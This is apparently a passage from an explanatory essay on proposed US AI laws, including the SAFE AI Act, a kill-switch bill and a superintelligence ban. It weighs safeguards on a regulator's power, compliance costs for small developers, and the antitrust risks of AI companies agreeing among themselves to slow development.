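- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the cyber capabilities of frontier models kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

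Two other bills could affect open weights more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. No developer can do that to a model running on someone else's computer, so the bill might effectively ban open weights for any model it covered. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and want to outlaw superintelligent AI. Their ban would make it illegal for any company or government to hold that power, but it would have to be enforced in secret laboratories and other countries too.

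### Who would check the regulator?

A regulator that can block a model could also block a company because its owner has angered the president. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave well but nothing about how to make the officials who would control it behave well. He calls the plan "Skynet with a press office", in a remark quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He also expects the big laboratories to write the rules and keep competitors out.

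The first charge is not quite fair. In his June essay, Amodei would limit the power to block releases to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and says that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of powerful AI. But he does not describe those protections in any detail. His November proposal to stop training as well as release would reach much further into a company's work, so it needs stronger protections.

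A regulator that can only block AI models is less dangerous than one that can also command them, because it cannot use them to monitor citizens or run an army. It can still favour one company by blocking its rivals, or take away people's alternatives by blocking every open model. If its evaluators work inside the laboratories, it may also learn about capabilities and discoveries unknown to the public.

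However, the US government already exercised much of this power in 2026 without a dedicated regulator. It forced the suspension of Fable without giving Anthropic specific details of its concern, and it punished the company in the dispute over military contracts. A well-written law could make such decisions less arbitrary by requiring the regulator to give written reasons, having a different body carry out the tests, and ending each order after 30 days unless a court extended it. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a judge could see it. Customers as well as developers should be able to appeal, since a hospital may lose more from a sudden suspension than the company that supplies it.

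Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, which partly supports Le Pogam's concern about incumbents. If complying with the rules cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 2% for one that takes in $500 million, and the whole budget of a small start-up. Revenue thresholds like New York's exempt the start-up, but they could also leave a loophole, because a small company can fine-tune a powerful open model, and a wealthy backer can finance a dangerous one before it earns anything. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would be fairer, provided the government or a public centre paid for small developers' tests.

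Amodei's other proposals would leave some power outside the federal regulator. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both. State governments, juries and injured customers could then act even if the federal regulator were captured or intimidated. But companies might face many different rules, and a lawsuit may do little for someone who has already suffered a catastrophe.

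### When competitors agree to be careful

Companies could try to make a regulator unnecessary by agreeing on safeguards themselves. Amodei has welcomed voluntary commitments, but warns that a single company's withdrawal could put the public at risk. Such agreements can also break the law in the United States, where the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe work.

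An agreement to share information about cyberattacks or ways of testing models would be fairly easy to defend, because it need not reduce competition. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, since customers would have fewer products to choose from. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Public statements alone do not prove that competitors agreed on anything, though a court might consider them as evidence. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and a waiting period imposed by Congress would not depend on an agreement between them.

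Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance seems safer for customers. If the three largest providers agreed to block help with biological weapons, few people would lose anything they were entitled to. If they also agreed on which medical questions to refuse, or which organisations to trust, a clinic that one of them turned away could not use the others either. Any exemption should therefore cover only named dangers, expire after a fixed period and require the companies to publish what they have agreed.
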